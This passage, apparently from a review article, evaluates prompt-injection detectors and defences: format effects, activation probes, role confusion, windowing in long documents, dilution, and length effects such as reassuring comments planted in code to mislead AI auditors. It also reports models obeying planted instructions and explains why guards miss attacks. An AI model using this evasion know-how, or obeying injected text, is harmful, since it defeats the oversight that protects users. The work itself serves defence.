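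The evidence for this is good but limited. Liu could audit only two detectors, and the searches would have missed paraphrased copies. Prompt Guard 2 also fits the explanation poorly. Its documentation mentions no training on agent data, but both versions caught more than half of the attacks on both agent benchmarks with almost no false alarms. AgentDojo's attacks are mostly explicit commands addressed to the model, some with the stock override phrase that sharply raised Prompt Guard 2's scores in the contract study. This familiar wording may have helped Prompt Guard 2 detect the attacks despite the unfamiliar format.

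The benchmarks also differ in what they count as an attack. Many of BIPIA's injections ask for an unrelated but harmless task, like the poem about cats. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the first version of Prompt Guard caught 39%, and no other approach caught more than 20%. Biswas left such requests out of his BIPIA tests because a guard's low scores for them are arguably correct. Part of PIGuard's lead on BIPIA therefore comes from a broader definition of an attack and a familiar format.

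In every set of attacks that Biswas tried, the ones that ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2 missed scored about 0.01 or less on average, so they were not borderline cases that an operator could send for a second check.

### Changing only the format

Comparisons between benchmarks cannot isolate the effect of format, because benchmarks also differ in topic, attack wording and the attacker's goal. Liu isolated it by changing the format while keeping the content the same. Removing the keys from AgentDojo's YAML, so that PIGuard received only the values, cut false alarms by about two thirds, from 20.0% to 6.7%, but barely changed the share of attacks caught, which went from 73.1% to 74.3%.

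README files, the pages that introduce software projects, gave a similar result. They are full of tables, badges and links, and PIGuard flagged 24.6% of harmless excerpts from them. After Liu stripped the markup, PIGuard's rate fell to 5.6%, and ProtectAI v2's fell from 9.8% to 4.2%.

Sheltron accepts a label for a text's source. Labeling the same τ-bench outputs as tool results, instead of using the catch-all category "other", reduced false alarms from 85.6% to 4.4%.

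These changes are easy to make and help an operator who uses the default threshold, but they help much less at a 1% FPR. Without the YAML keys, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the AgentDojo attacks at that setting, and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2%. Sheltron caught 20.1% with the correct label, compared with 30.3% with the generic one. The few harmless outputs with the highest scores determine a strict threshold, and cleaning up the format evidently left enough of them to keep the threshold high.

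### Position, length and the attack's wrapper

Kale and Vishwanath investigated whether activation probes detect an injection itself or the circumstances in which it arrives, such as its place in the conversation. In the usual test, the positive examples are the moments just after an agent has received injected text. The negative examples are earlier or later moments in the same conversations, and they usually follow shorter tool outputs.

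That is why the classifier given only seven numbers about position and length reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. With the four position numbers alone, it reached 0.80 to 0.86. The length numbers accounted for the rest, because an injection makes a tool output longer.

To remove these clues, Kale and Vishwanath built two kinds of harmless comparison for each attack. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task, run without the injection. A look-alike keeps the attack's wrapper but has a harmless message inside. The wrapper was a marked-off block addressed to the agent and signed with the user's name.

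In one example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the agent opens the bill file. In the attack, the wrapper in the file contains a request to transfer money to a stranger. In the look-alike, the wrapper contains a notice that a planning meeting has moved to Friday. The clean twin contains only the bill. The seven-number classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 when separating attacks from clean twins, and to between 0.59 and 0.65 when separating attacks from look-alikes.

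The table shows how often conventionally trained probes flagged each kind of text at the default threshold, as medians over six models. New applications are those absent from the probe's training data.

| Text in the tool output | Should the probe flag it? | Flagged, familiar applications | Flagged, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without the wrapper | Yes | 98% | 95% |
| Look-alike | No | 98% | 94% |
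| Harmless instruction to a person | No | 90% | 82% |
| Clean twin | No | 80% | 70% |

In familiar applications, the attack's wrapper alone was enough to trigger a flag. The probes flagged a meeting notice inside the wrapper as often as they flagged a real attack without it.

With a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of normal outputs from the training applications, the probes flagged 22% of look-alikes in familiar applications but still 52% in new ones. Kale and Vishwanath reduced both figures by retraining the probes with clean twins and look-alikes as matched negatives.

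Classifiers that process only text can also learn the wrapper. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on word counts from the latest tool output, so it had no information about position. It flagged 81% of look-alikes in familiar applications. In new applications its scores were much lower overall, but it still ranked most look-alikes above their clean counterparts.

All these attacks come from AgentDojo, where injections arrive at predictable moments and the same wrapper appears many times. Real attacks may provide fewer of these clues, and a probe that depends on the clues would then do worse than it did in testing.

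### Who appears to be speaking

Role tags are also part of the layout around an instruction. A chat model receives a conversation as one string of text, and software inserts tags to mark which parts are system instructions, user messages, the model's replies, its private reasoning and tool outputs. Developers train models to follow instructions in user messages and to treat tool outputs as information. If models kept track of the tags reliably, they would treat a command in a web page as information too, however it was phrased.

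Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured whether models do this. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of the five tags in turn and trained a linear probe to identify the tag from the activations at each token. Since the words were the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag.

They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In the passages where the model had reasoned privately, the probe gave an average probability of 85% that the tokens were reasoning. The average was 83% when the researchers deleted every tag and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside user tags. In the latter case, the probability that the tokens were user text was only 2%. The activations that normally mark a passage as reasoning depended on how the passage was written, even when the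 tags labeled it as user text.

This test kept the content and order of the conversation as well as its style, so it can't show that style alone was responsible. Paraphrasing provides better evidence. Ye and colleagues built an attack that exploits this confusion, and it succeeded 61% of the time. When they paraphrased it to remove the imitated style but keep the argument, it succeeded only 10% of the time. Leading closed models now mostly resist the attack.

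Role confusion also correlated with the success of more ordinary injections. Ye and colleagues planted a command in a web page that an agent was summarising, and introduced it in 212 ways. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command's activations looked least like user text, and 70% of the time when they looked most like it. The probe needed only the input, so a monitor could calculate the same score before the agent acts. The correlation doesn't establish cause, however, because some introductions may have made the command clearer as well as more like a user's.

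Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested five detection methods that use a model's internals, including a version of the role probe. They put 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless documents into the same template so that the layout could not distinguish them. Overall AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.94 across the five methods and two models. The exposure probe, which follows the same training procedure as Kale and Vishwanath's conventional probes, had scored 0.93 to 0.98 in its developers' AgentDojo tests but scored 0.84 and 0.68 here. The new template was also unlike the probe's training data, so the matched layout was not the only change.

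The researchers then compared attacks that the model obeyed with those it did not:

| Method | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, not obeyed | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield, trained to detect injected prompts | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| J-Lens, based on attack-related concepts | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Exposure probe | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Role probe | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
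| Attention Tracker | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The figures are AUROCs against the same harmless documents. PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting attacks that failed, much as the monitors in Karne's study mostly caught requests the model would have refused. The role probe and Attention Tracker were better at detecting attacks that worked. The role probe here measured how closely the outside text resembled system instructions, while Attention Tracker measures how much of the model's attention goes to the outside text instead of the user's task.

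Gupta and Tembey suggest that these methods measure an injection's influence on the model, whereas PIShield and J-Lens measure whether the model has recognised it. Another possible explanation is that a detector responded to text the researchers added to some failed attacks to make them work, or to the length of that text, which presented the instruction as authoritative. These strengthened attacks make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma but only 53 of 800 on Qwen. The pattern is the same on both models, so the added text is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

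### One web page in several formats

A browser agent can receive the same web page in several forms. HTML is the code a browser uses to draw the page. Markdown keeps the text and uses a few symbols for headings and links. The accessibility tree, which browsers provide for screen readers, is a structured list of the page's headings, buttons and other elements.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared detection across these formats. Its benchmark has 38,675 pairs of pages, each with an attacked page and a copy without the injection. In 32,187 pairs, the injection came from a real website that a browser agent had visited between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept the injection's wording and rewrote private details on the rest of the page. They also used a language model to check that the injection survived conversion into every format.

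They tested sixteen models as judges on 9,175 pairs, along with BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector they had trained on other pairs from the benchmark. The table gives recall followed by the false-positive rate. Recall was calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive rate, which is possible because the test has equal numbers of attacked and clean pages.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
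|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% / 1% | 94% / 7% | 92% / 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% / 14% | 97% / 15% | 96% / 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% / 21% | 97% / 21% | 97% / 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% / 67% | 94% / 69% | 98% / 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% / 46% | 88% / 33% | 90% / 26% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 95% / 48% | 72% / 29% | 90% / 39% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 74% / 30% | 62% / 15% | 74% / 35% |

The format hardly affected GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5, but it changed the smaller models' verdicts considerably. GPT-5.4 nano's recall was 23 percentage points lower on Markdown than on HTML. Its false-positive rate was also 19 points lower, so its overall accuracy fell by less than two points. GPT-OSS was slightly more accurate on Markdown, although it caught fewer attacks. For these two models, the format mostly changed how readily they flagged a page and had little effect on how well they told attacked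 pages from clean ones.

BrowseSafe-Guard's lead should be treated with the same caution as PIGuard's result on BIPIA, because its training pages came from the same collection as its test pages. A judge's false-alarm rate can also vary widely between uses. Haiku flagged at most 5% of harmless documents in the contract study, but about two thirds of harmless web pages here, where the prompt was also different.

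The conversion to Markdown reduced recall by 14 to 16 points for attacks that tried to change the agent's role, override its preferences or tempt it with supposedly available tools. Recall fell by only 4 points for attacks with an explicit command to ignore earlier instructions, a stock phrase that remained recognisable in either format.

Checking several formats catches more attacks. GPT-OSS caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single format and 87.7% when a flag in any of the three formats counted. False alarms also add up across formats, but Chen and colleagues do not report the combined rate. It must be at least 35%, the rate for the accessibility tree alone, and could be as high as 80%. They also did not run the same format three times for comparison, so some of the gain in detection may come from variation between runs.

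Changing the format affected the rankings less than changing the benchmark did. The rank correlation between HTML and Markdown was 0.79, far above the 0.01 to 0.31 that Liu found between benchmarks. The two studies used different detectors and measures of success, but the gap suggests that format explains only part of Liu's result. The benchmarks also differed in their attacks and surrounding text.

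Attacks were much harder for some models to detect in screenshots of the pages than in text. GPT-5.4 nano caught only about a quarter of the attacks in screenshots, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did almost as well as it had on text.

Chen and colleagues also gave fifteen of the models the attacked pages as part of a user's task. In 74% of the 11,035 cases where a model followed the injection, it had flagged the same page when asked only to classify it. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5. A model's ability to recognise injections when classifying pages is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will ignore them when using those pages for a task.

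## Short instructions inside long documents

A guard with a 512-token limit can process a password confirmation or a calendar entry whole, but it has to process a contract in windows. Flagging the file if any window scores above the threshold is equivalent to scoring the file by its highest-scoring window.

The median contract that Heimann and colleagues tested was split into 13 windows, and the longest into 358. For most guards the windows did not overlap, so a planted instruction could be split between two of them. Overlapping windows reduce that risk but add more windows to score.

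Windowing can fail in both directions: the ordinary text in a window may drown out a short instruction, and extra windows add false alarms.

### How false alarms accumulate

If each harmless window has a probability *p* of a false alarm, and the *N* windows of a document are independent, the probability that the document gets flagged is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *p* at 1% and 40 windows, the document's rate is 1 − 0.99^40, or 33%. To keep it at a chosen level α, the per-window rate must be 1 − (1 − α)^(1/*N*).

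| Windows in the document | Chance of a false alarm at 1% per window | Per-window rate needed for 1% per document |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 13 | 12% | 0.077% |
| 40 | 33% | 0.025% |
| 358 | 97% | 0.0028% |

A rate of 0.025% is one false alarm in 4,000 windows, so an operator would need tens of thousands of harmless windows to set that threshold with any confidence.

Windows from the same contract are not independent, because they share a drafter, a subject and a layout. If a guard reacts to the way one contract numbers its clauses, it will probably flag several of that contract's windows, so false alarms will be concentrated in a few documents. If all the windows in a document always got the same result, a 1% false-alarm rate per window would stay 1% per document at any length. For a document with 40 windows, the real rate will usually lie between 1% and the 33% expected if windows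 were independent.

Heimann and colleagues inserted each of 14 texts, including two harmless ones, into each of 60 contracts and calculated how much of the variation in a guard's scores came from the contract and how much from the inserted text. For ProtectAI v2, in one of the two collections, the contract accounted for 97.6% of the variation and the inserted text for essentially none. For Prompt Guard 2 86M, the inserted text accounted for about 80% or more. Results like ProtectAI v2's arise partly because a document's score is the highest score among its windows. If one window of the original contract already scores close to 1, text inserted elsewhere can barely raise the document's score.

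The number of windows also does not reliably predict how often a guard raises false alarms on real files. The public contracts averaged 21 windows and the private ones 14.7, yet six of the eleven guards flagged a smaller share of the public contracts. Counting false alarms per document, on the kind of files the system will receive, is therefore better than estimating them from a rate per window.

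### When the ranking holds and the threshold fails

Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, measured how text length affects DeFuse, a detector they built for injections that stay dormant until a later event in the conversation. DeFuse scores 15-word windows that start every five words and uses the highest score. The researchers tested it at seven lengths, using 500 harmless slices of Hillary Clinton's published emails and 500 slices with an injection in the middle at each length. Four of the lengths are shown here.

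| Length of email text | Windows, harmless version | AUROC | Harmless documents flagged at 0.5 | Recall with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 2 | 1.000 | 6.4% | 99.8% |
| 100 words | 18 | 1.000 | 30.6% | 99.2% |
| 500 words | 98 | 1.000 | 85.6% | 96.2% |
| 2,000 words | 398 | 0.998 | 100% | 96.8% |

DeFuse ranked attacks above harmless documents almost perfectly at every length, but at the default threshold it flagged every harmless 2,000-word document. The last column shows that a usable threshold existed at each length, though the researchers needed the test documents' labels to find it exactly. Moving the injection to the beginning or end of a 100-word document made no measurable difference.

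The figures also show that errors in different windows are correlated. If they were independent, a false-positive rate of 6.4% with two windows would imply about 45% with 18 and 96% with 98. The observed rates were lower, at 31% and 86%. Neighbouring windows share ten of their 15 words, so their errors tend to coincide.

A threshold set on short documents produces many more false positives on long ones. Szczepaniak and colleagues chose a threshold that should flag 5% of harmless Enron emails, which have a median length of 200 words. It flagged 46% of Wikipedia articles (median 979 words) and 84% of US government reports (median 6,690 words). The researchers attribute this to the number of windows rather than the subject matter, and a second test mostly supports their explanation. When they cut all the documents to 100 words and reset the threshold in the same way, the false-positive rate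 stayed between 3.6% and 8.5% in all five collections. But the Wikipedia rate was still more than twice the Enron rate, so the type of text has some effect.

A separate threshold for each range of lengths could fix this, but only if the highest scores are spread out enough for a threshold to fall between them. On the outputs of a live agent's tools, DeFuse gave 4.5% of harmless outputs a score of at least 0.9999, and the researchers could not set a threshold with a 1% false positive rate. At the nearest lower rate they could set, 0.1%, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% with no defence. At a 5% false positive rate, 3.0% of attacks succeeded.

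DeFuse's near-perfect ranking also depends on familiar phrasing. The researchers generated its training attacks from templates. In 100-word documents containing attacks built from templates and components not used in training, its recall was 88% at a 4.7% false positive rate.

### Diluted or never recognised

DeFuse kept its signal in long documents because each window is so short that an injection fills most of it. Detection is harder for a guard with a 512-token window. When such a guard misses an instruction, the surrounding text may have diluted a signal it would otherwise have detected, or the guard may be unable to detect that kind of instruction in any setting. A smaller window might help, but only if the cause is dilution.

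To tell these apart, Heimann and colleagues scored each instruction twice, once alone and once inside a contract. Four of their nine in-scope attacks are written like attacks on chatbots and five like contract clauses. The table leaves out the four guards that flagged most of the 60 contracts before the researchers inserted anything. For each remaining guard, the document columns cover only instructions that the guard flagged when it scored them alone and contracts that it passed as clean before the insertion.

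| Guard | Chat-style, flagged alone | Documents flagged | Legal-style, flagged alone | Documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Labs | 4 of 4 | 99% | 2 of 5 | 54% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 2 of 4 | 90% | 0 of 5 | – |
| Prompt Guard 1 86M | 3 of 4 | 67% | 2 of 5 | 3% |
| Wolf Defender | 3 of 4 | 67% | 0 of 5 | – |
| PIGuard | 4 of 4 | 54% | 1 of 5 | 5% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3 of 4 | 2% | 0 of 5 | – |
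| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0 of 4 | – | 0 of 5 | – |

ProtectAI v1 is the clearest case of dilution. It flagged three of the four chat-style instructions when they appeared alone, but only 2% of the contracts that contained them. PIGuard lost about half of its detections when the instructions were placed in contracts.

The guards missed most of the legal-style instructions even when they saw them alone, with the seven guards flagging only five in 35 judgements. Three guards made those five flags, and two of them missed nearly all of the instructions they had flagged once these were placed inside contracts. The third, the Horizon Labs guard, flagged 54% of the documents, but it also flagged 38% of the same contracts when the inserted text was harmless. Much of the 54% is therefore a reaction to the insertion itself rather than to the adversarial instruction.

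Dilution does not always prevent detection. Prompt Guard 2 86M flagged 90% of the contracts containing the two instructions it recognised, which were probably the two with the stock override phrase. The Horizon Labs guard flagged 99%, even though it uses 2,048-token windows, where the same instruction takes up about a quarter of the share it would in a 512-token window. Its training on planted instructions may explain why the lower share had so little effect.

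The division between the two failures depends on the threshold. An instruction that scored 0.45 alone would count as one the guard was unable to detect, even though the guard would have caught it at a slightly lower threshold. The comparison also changes two things at once, because putting an instruction inside a contract both reduces its share of the window and surrounds it with contract text.

### Length or surrounding meaning

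Biswas separated these two changes. When he placed his test instructions inside documents instead of presenting them alone, ProtectAI v2's average score fell from 0.523 to 0.070 for the harmless-sounding instructions and from 0.226 to 0.086 for the harmful ones.

To test whether the extra length was responsible, Biswas surrounded the harmless-sounding instructions with up to 600 characters of either a coherent, harmless document or neutral padding. At 600 characters, ProtectAI v2 gave the instructions an average score of 0.007 in the document and 0.600 in the padding. The instructions made up the same share of the characters in both, so a small share alone can't explain the low score. Truncation can't explain it either, because 600 characters of English is roughly 130 tokens. The difference came from what the surrounding text said, or at least from what kind of text it was.

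ProtectAI v2 often flags strange but harmless text, and neutral padding is itself strange, so the padding may account for some of the 0.600. Scoring each filler without an instruction would show how much. The low score in coherent text is better supported, since the instruction alone scored 0.523.

Prompt Guard 2's scores stayed near zero in both kinds of filler at every length. It had also given these instructions almost no score on their own, so the filler had no signal to dilute. The contract study distinguishes this kind of failure from dilution by surrounding text, which is what happened with ProtectAI v2.

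Changing the threshold would not have made either guard reliable on Biswas's main test of instructions in emails and tables. With thresholds reset to flag 1% of harmless documents from the same source, ProtectAI v2 missed at least 98% of attacks, and Prompt Guard 2 86M missed 68% of the harmful instructions and 96% of the harmless-sounding ones. With DeFuse, by contrast, the scores separated attacks from harmless text and only the threshold was wrong. The documents in Biswas's test were short, with a median of 19 tokens and a maximum of 206, so even a little surrounding text was enough to hide an instruction from these guards.

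### Share and length without a coherent document

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) removed coherent context in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences at random into numbered lists and asked three language models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for the numbers of the harmful ones. The harmful sentences were hate speech, offensive language or toxic comments, and contained no injections. The lists ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and harmful sentences made up 5% to 50% of them. The researchers ran each combination of length and share 128 times, varying the two separately so they could see the effect of each.

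Recall fell as the lists grew longer. The models did best overall when about a quarter of the sentences were harmful, and they found explicit harm more reliably than implicit harm. They generally found harmful sentences more easily near the beginning of a list, although in longer lists they sometimes did as well in the middle.

Part of the effect of the share of harmful sentences is arithmetic. Ghorbanpour and Fraser scored overall performance with a measure that includes precision, the fraction of flagged sentences that are harmful. If a model catches 80% of harmful sentences and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, its precision is about 30% when 5% of the sentences are harmful and 89% when half are. Precision can therefore rise with share even if the model gets no better at recognising harm. Recall doesn't depend on share in this way, so its fall is better evidence that long inputs make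 harmful sentences harder to find.

The models did worse on lists than on single sentences in some respects, but not all. When Llama 3 8B judged the hate-speech data one sentence at a time, it caught 89% of the harmful sentences but labelled 71% of all sentences harmful, when only 38% were. When it judged the sentences in a list, its estimate of how many were harmful was much closer to the true number, though it still often picked the wrong ones. Splitting a text into very small pieces can thus raise both recall and false alarms.

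### Choosing a window size

Guards face the same trade-off. A 30-token instruction fills 6% of a 512-token window and 23% of a 128-token one, but there are four times as many of the smaller windows. Short fragments can also set off a guard directly. Heimann and colleagues chose 300 points in the middle of private contracts and scored fragments of two or more tokens starting at each point. Prompt Guard 1's flag rate fell by 37 percentage points between 64 and 96 tokens, so it would raise far more false alarms with 64-token windows than with 96-token ones. DistilBERT and deepset flagged nearly every fragment once it reached 16 to 24 tokens. Most of the guards almost never flagged the text at any length.

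Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, tested nine detectors with several window sizes. Smaller windows reduced misses for most detectors but caused many more false alarms. Larger windows did the reverse, and no size gave a good balance. The benchmark covers four language-model tasks: reviewing a scientific paper, screening a CV, summarising an email thread and reviewing a code change. The documents run from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, and each attack is written to look like a message from someone with authority over the task.

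The next table shows the main test, on 100 documents per job that a language model had written. The ranges cover the four jobs.

| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 100% | 100% |
| Known-answer detection | 100% | 100% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 86–100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 95–100% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 79–100% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0–4% | 2–63% |
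| PIShield | 0% | 15–87% |
| ProtectAI | 0% | 0% |
| Embedding-based detector | 0% | 0% |

Four of the nine detectors gave the same verdict on every document. PIShield did best, with no false alarms and recall above 50% on three of the four jobs, but it caught only 15% of attacks in email threads. Results on real papers, CVs, emails and code changes were similar.

Prompt Guard 2's false alarms are hard to reconcile with the contract study, in which it flagged about 1% of contracts or fewer. The most likely reason for the difference is that the main LongPIBench test gave detectors each document as a single input, far longer than the 512 tokens Meta specifies for Prompt Guard 2. If so, the table shows how the guard performs when an operator doesn't split documents into windows, and is weak evidence of how it performs when used as intended.

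### Models that read the whole file

An LLM judge can read a far longer text at once, which avoids the false alarms caused by checking a text in many windows. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) shows that length can impair these judges too. Cloudflare runs customers' small programs, called Workers, on its network and uses automated systems to look for abuse. Its analysts found one Worker filled with comments assuring any AI auditor that the code was safe. Comments are notes for human readers and have no effect when the program runs.

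The company then added such comments to 100 programs it had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, and asked seven unnamed models to classify them, in 18,400 calls. Without the comments, the models detected 67.3% of the programs on average. They detected 53.3% when the comments made up less than 1% of the file, and 99% when they made up more than 25%. A few reassuring comments apparently misled the models, but a large number made the programs easier to detect.

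File size may explain much of both the fall to 53% and the rise to 99%. The models detected nearly all programs under 500 kilobytes, but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes, with or without misleading comments. A given set of comments makes up a smaller share of a larger file, so the group below 1% probably contains more large files, which are hard to classify anyway. The group above 25% probably contains more small files, which the models would have detected without any comments.

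Grouping the results by number of comments is fairer, because it compares the same underlying programs. One model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67% with 20 comments or fewer. At 1,000 comments, some models moved back towards their original rates, and another model reached 91%. A third model did worse at every number of comments, and almost equally so with a few as with 1,000. So adding more misleading text does not always increase its effect, and the effect varies a lot between models. Cloudflare also excluded replies in the wrong format, which two of the models gave at 1,000 comments, but an automated system that needs a clear verdict can't ignore those replies.

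The drop on large files is the bigger effect, and it has two possible causes. Many of these files consist mostly of standard software libraries, so the harmful lines make up a tiny share. Cloudflare also had to shorten 47 of the programs to fit the models' limits, which may have removed the harmful lines. The company reports misses even when everything fitted, which suggests that the small share of harmful lines is one cause, but it doesn't say how many misses each cause explains. Its advice includes deleting comments before the audit, since they don't affect what the program does, and cutting library code before the program's own code when a file is too long.

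Phishing emails sometimes contain padding with no instruction or reassurance. In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott, of the email-security company Sublime Security, described two scam messages with long passages that recipients couldn't see. A fake cloud-storage notice hid the text of a sportswear newsletter, and a fake health-insurance message hid part of a romance novel. The senders presumably hoped that a classifier would average the scam with the harmless text and let the message through.

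Sublime's system caught both messages. It could use signals that padding doesn't affect, such as suspicious links and a sender who had never written to the recipient before. Bertiger and Wescott think padding could change the verdict when those signals are weak. "We did not see it work," Wescott told IT Brew, a technology news site, though he had counted a few dozen separate cases that week alone. A security company has better records of the attacks it notices than of those it misses, so his account is good evidence that attackers use padding but weak evidence that padding fails. Sublime has not published a comparison of the same messages with and without padding.

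### The same attack in a longer document

Liu and colleagues tested defences for paper review by supplying either the abstract, the abstract with two sections, or the full paper, while keeping the paper, the attack and the model the same. They measured how often the attack succeeded against defended models, not whether classifiers detected it.

Without a defence, the attack succeeded 92% of the time with the abstract alone and 98% with the full paper. Against MetaSecAlign 8B, a model fine-tuned to ignore instructions in outside text, the attack succeeded 0% of the time with the abstract, 2% with two more sections and 78% with the full paper. Against PromptLocate, which finds injected text and deletes it, the rates were 13%, 19% and 45%. The real increases were probably larger, because these full-paper figures match the averages over all four jobs in the benchmark, while the study's separate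 results for paper review are 100% for MetaSecAlign and 56% for PromptLocate.

PromptLocate's failures show that detecting an attack in a long document is not enough to stop it. PromptLocate relies on DataSentinel to detect attacks, and DataSentinel flagged every paper in the main test, both attacked and harmless. The successful attacks must have worked because PromptLocate failed to find or fully remove the adversarial instructions.

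Liu and colleagues can't say whether the added text weakened the defences by dilution or by changing the position of the injected instruction relative to the trusted one. In a separate test without defences, moving the injection within the document changed its success rate by up to 34 percentage points, so position could matter a lot.

In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) built a larger paired test from 694 short passages, each with a question and an injection. They had a language model lengthen each passage by writing more text on the same topic before and after the sentence containing the answer. The long versions, a benchmark called LC-Inj-SQuAD, average 4,032 words. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over five attack types.

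| Defence | Short passage | Long passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 76% |
| Reminder not to follow instructions in the text | 43% | 81% |
| Warning about malicious content | 51% | 80% |
| RAGDefender, which filters out passages by grouping similar ones | 52% | 81% |
| Markers around the outside text | 57% | 58% |
| User's question repeated after the text | 29% | 25% |
| MINE | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Without defences, the model was only slightly more vulnerable in long passages, and the rates for two other models changed by about three points or less. Length mainly weakened particular defences. The reminder lost all its benefit, and Phan and colleagues suggest that the longer text diluted it. Repeating the question after the text worked as well as before, perhaps because the repeated question comes right before the model's answer, however long the document is.

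MINE, the researchers' own defence, makes no attempt to detect attacks. It divides the text into short spans and keeps those that best match the user's question and one another. More precisely, it looks for the selection that maximises

−½ log(1 − *s*²) − 0.4*V*,

where *s* is the similarity between the question and the average of the selected spans, and *V* is how widely those spans differ in meaning. The first part rewards relevance and the second penalises outliers, which an injection on an unrelated subject usually is. MINE keeps 40 spans from a long passage and five from a short one, so the main model never receives most of a long document.

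MINE offers weaker protection against an attacker who knows how it works. Attacks designed for it succeeded 4.8% of the time in short passages and 23.2% in long ones, where the larger selection leaves more room for an injection. The approach suits questions that a few sentences can answer, but a lawyer who asks for every unusual obligation in a contract needs the whole document read, including the clauses that resemble nothing else in it.

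## How to test the effect of style and density

Surrounding text can hide one style of instruction more than another. In the contract study, Prompt Guard 1 still detected most of the chat-style instructions it had caught on their own when they were placed inside contracts, but almost none of the legal-style ones. But the two sets of instructions did not all ask for the same things, so the gap may not come from style. To settle the question, an experiment has to test each style at several payload shares while keeping the purpose of the instructions the same.

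### Crossing style, share and purpose

A factorial experiment tests every combination of the factors it varies. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a museum's visitor guide. The attack is a sentence in the guide that tells the assistant to end its summary with the word "marmalade". The attack is harmless, and a program can check whether it worked by reading the summary's last word. The matched negative is a sentence that tells visitors to say "marmalade" at the ticket desk for a discount.

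The experimenters would write each sentence in three styles, such as a plain command, a polite aside and a statement of the museum's policy. A 30-token sentence makes up 50% of a 60-token input, 20% of a 150-token input and 6% of a 500-token input, and all three inputs fit in a 512-token window. Three styles, three shares and two purposes give 18 combinations, or cells. Every cell should use the same tasks and host documents, because a guard's score can depend more on the host document than on the inserted text.

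The gap between the flag rates for attacks and matched negatives matters more than recall alone. Suppose a guard flags 90% of attacks and 60% of negatives when they are written as commands, but 50% of attacks and 20% of negatives when they are written as polite asides. Recall is 40 points lower for the polite asides, but the gap is 30 points in both styles. The polite wording has mostly made the guard flag both attacks and negatives less often, which a lower threshold might fix. If the guard instead flagged 50% of both the polite attacks and the polite negatives, it would no longer distinguish between them.

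Harmless test instructions are suitable for injection guards, because an injection need not ask for anything harmful. Testing a guard such as Llama Guard 3 requires harmful requests from an established benchmark, because it is designed to detect harmful content and should not flag an instruction about marmalade. Even for injection guards, results from harmless instructions may not fully apply to harmful ones, since Prompt Guard 2 gives harmful instructions somewhat higher scores.

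Several studies contain parts of this design. Ghorbanpour and Fraser varied the type, share and position of harmful text, but their explicit and implicit examples were unrelated sentences, and they compared the two types only in 1,500-token lists where a quarter of the sentences were harmful. Heimann and colleagues matched their 504 sentences closely but scored each one only in isolation. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) sorted existing test prompts by length and complexity and found that no family of detectors was best in every group. Sorting can't show that length caused the differences, because long and short prompts in a benchmark may also contain different attacks. None of these studies crosses matched wordings with several payload shares, so they don't show how strongly wording and payload share interact.

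### Keeping the purpose fixed

Rewording a request can accidentally change the task. For example, a softer version of the marmalade instruction might only suggest mentioning the word somewhere. Karne had the judges check that a full answer to the new version would satisfy the original request, and vice versa. For an injection, the equivalent test is whether an agent would do the same thing whichever version it obeyed.

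People should check the wording too. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) describes such a check on instructions for robots. Claude Opus 5 wrote four versions of each instruction, keeping the physical task the same and changing the reason for it. The reason was harmless in one version and harmful in the other three, where it ranged from implied to plainly stated. All four versions had 37 to 41 tokens, so length can't explain a difference between them. It might in Karne's data, where the indirect versions were the longest.

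Two annotators who did not know the intended level saw harmful intent in 82% of the most indirect versions, 100% of the bluntest and 10% of the harmless controls. A guard that flags 82% of the most indirect versions would therefore match the annotators and may be doing as well as anyone could expect. This comparison is rough because the annotators labelled only 50 instructions per level and their agreement was moderate (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

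### Separating share from length

In the museum example, the payload stays at 30 tokens, so a smaller share always means a longer input. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) separates the effects of share and length. The researchers surrounded unsafe text with neutral Wikipedia passages, which lowers its share as the input grows. As a control, they repeated the unsafe text until it filled the same length, which keeps its share at 100%. The table shows average recall across the guards they tested.

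| Input | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
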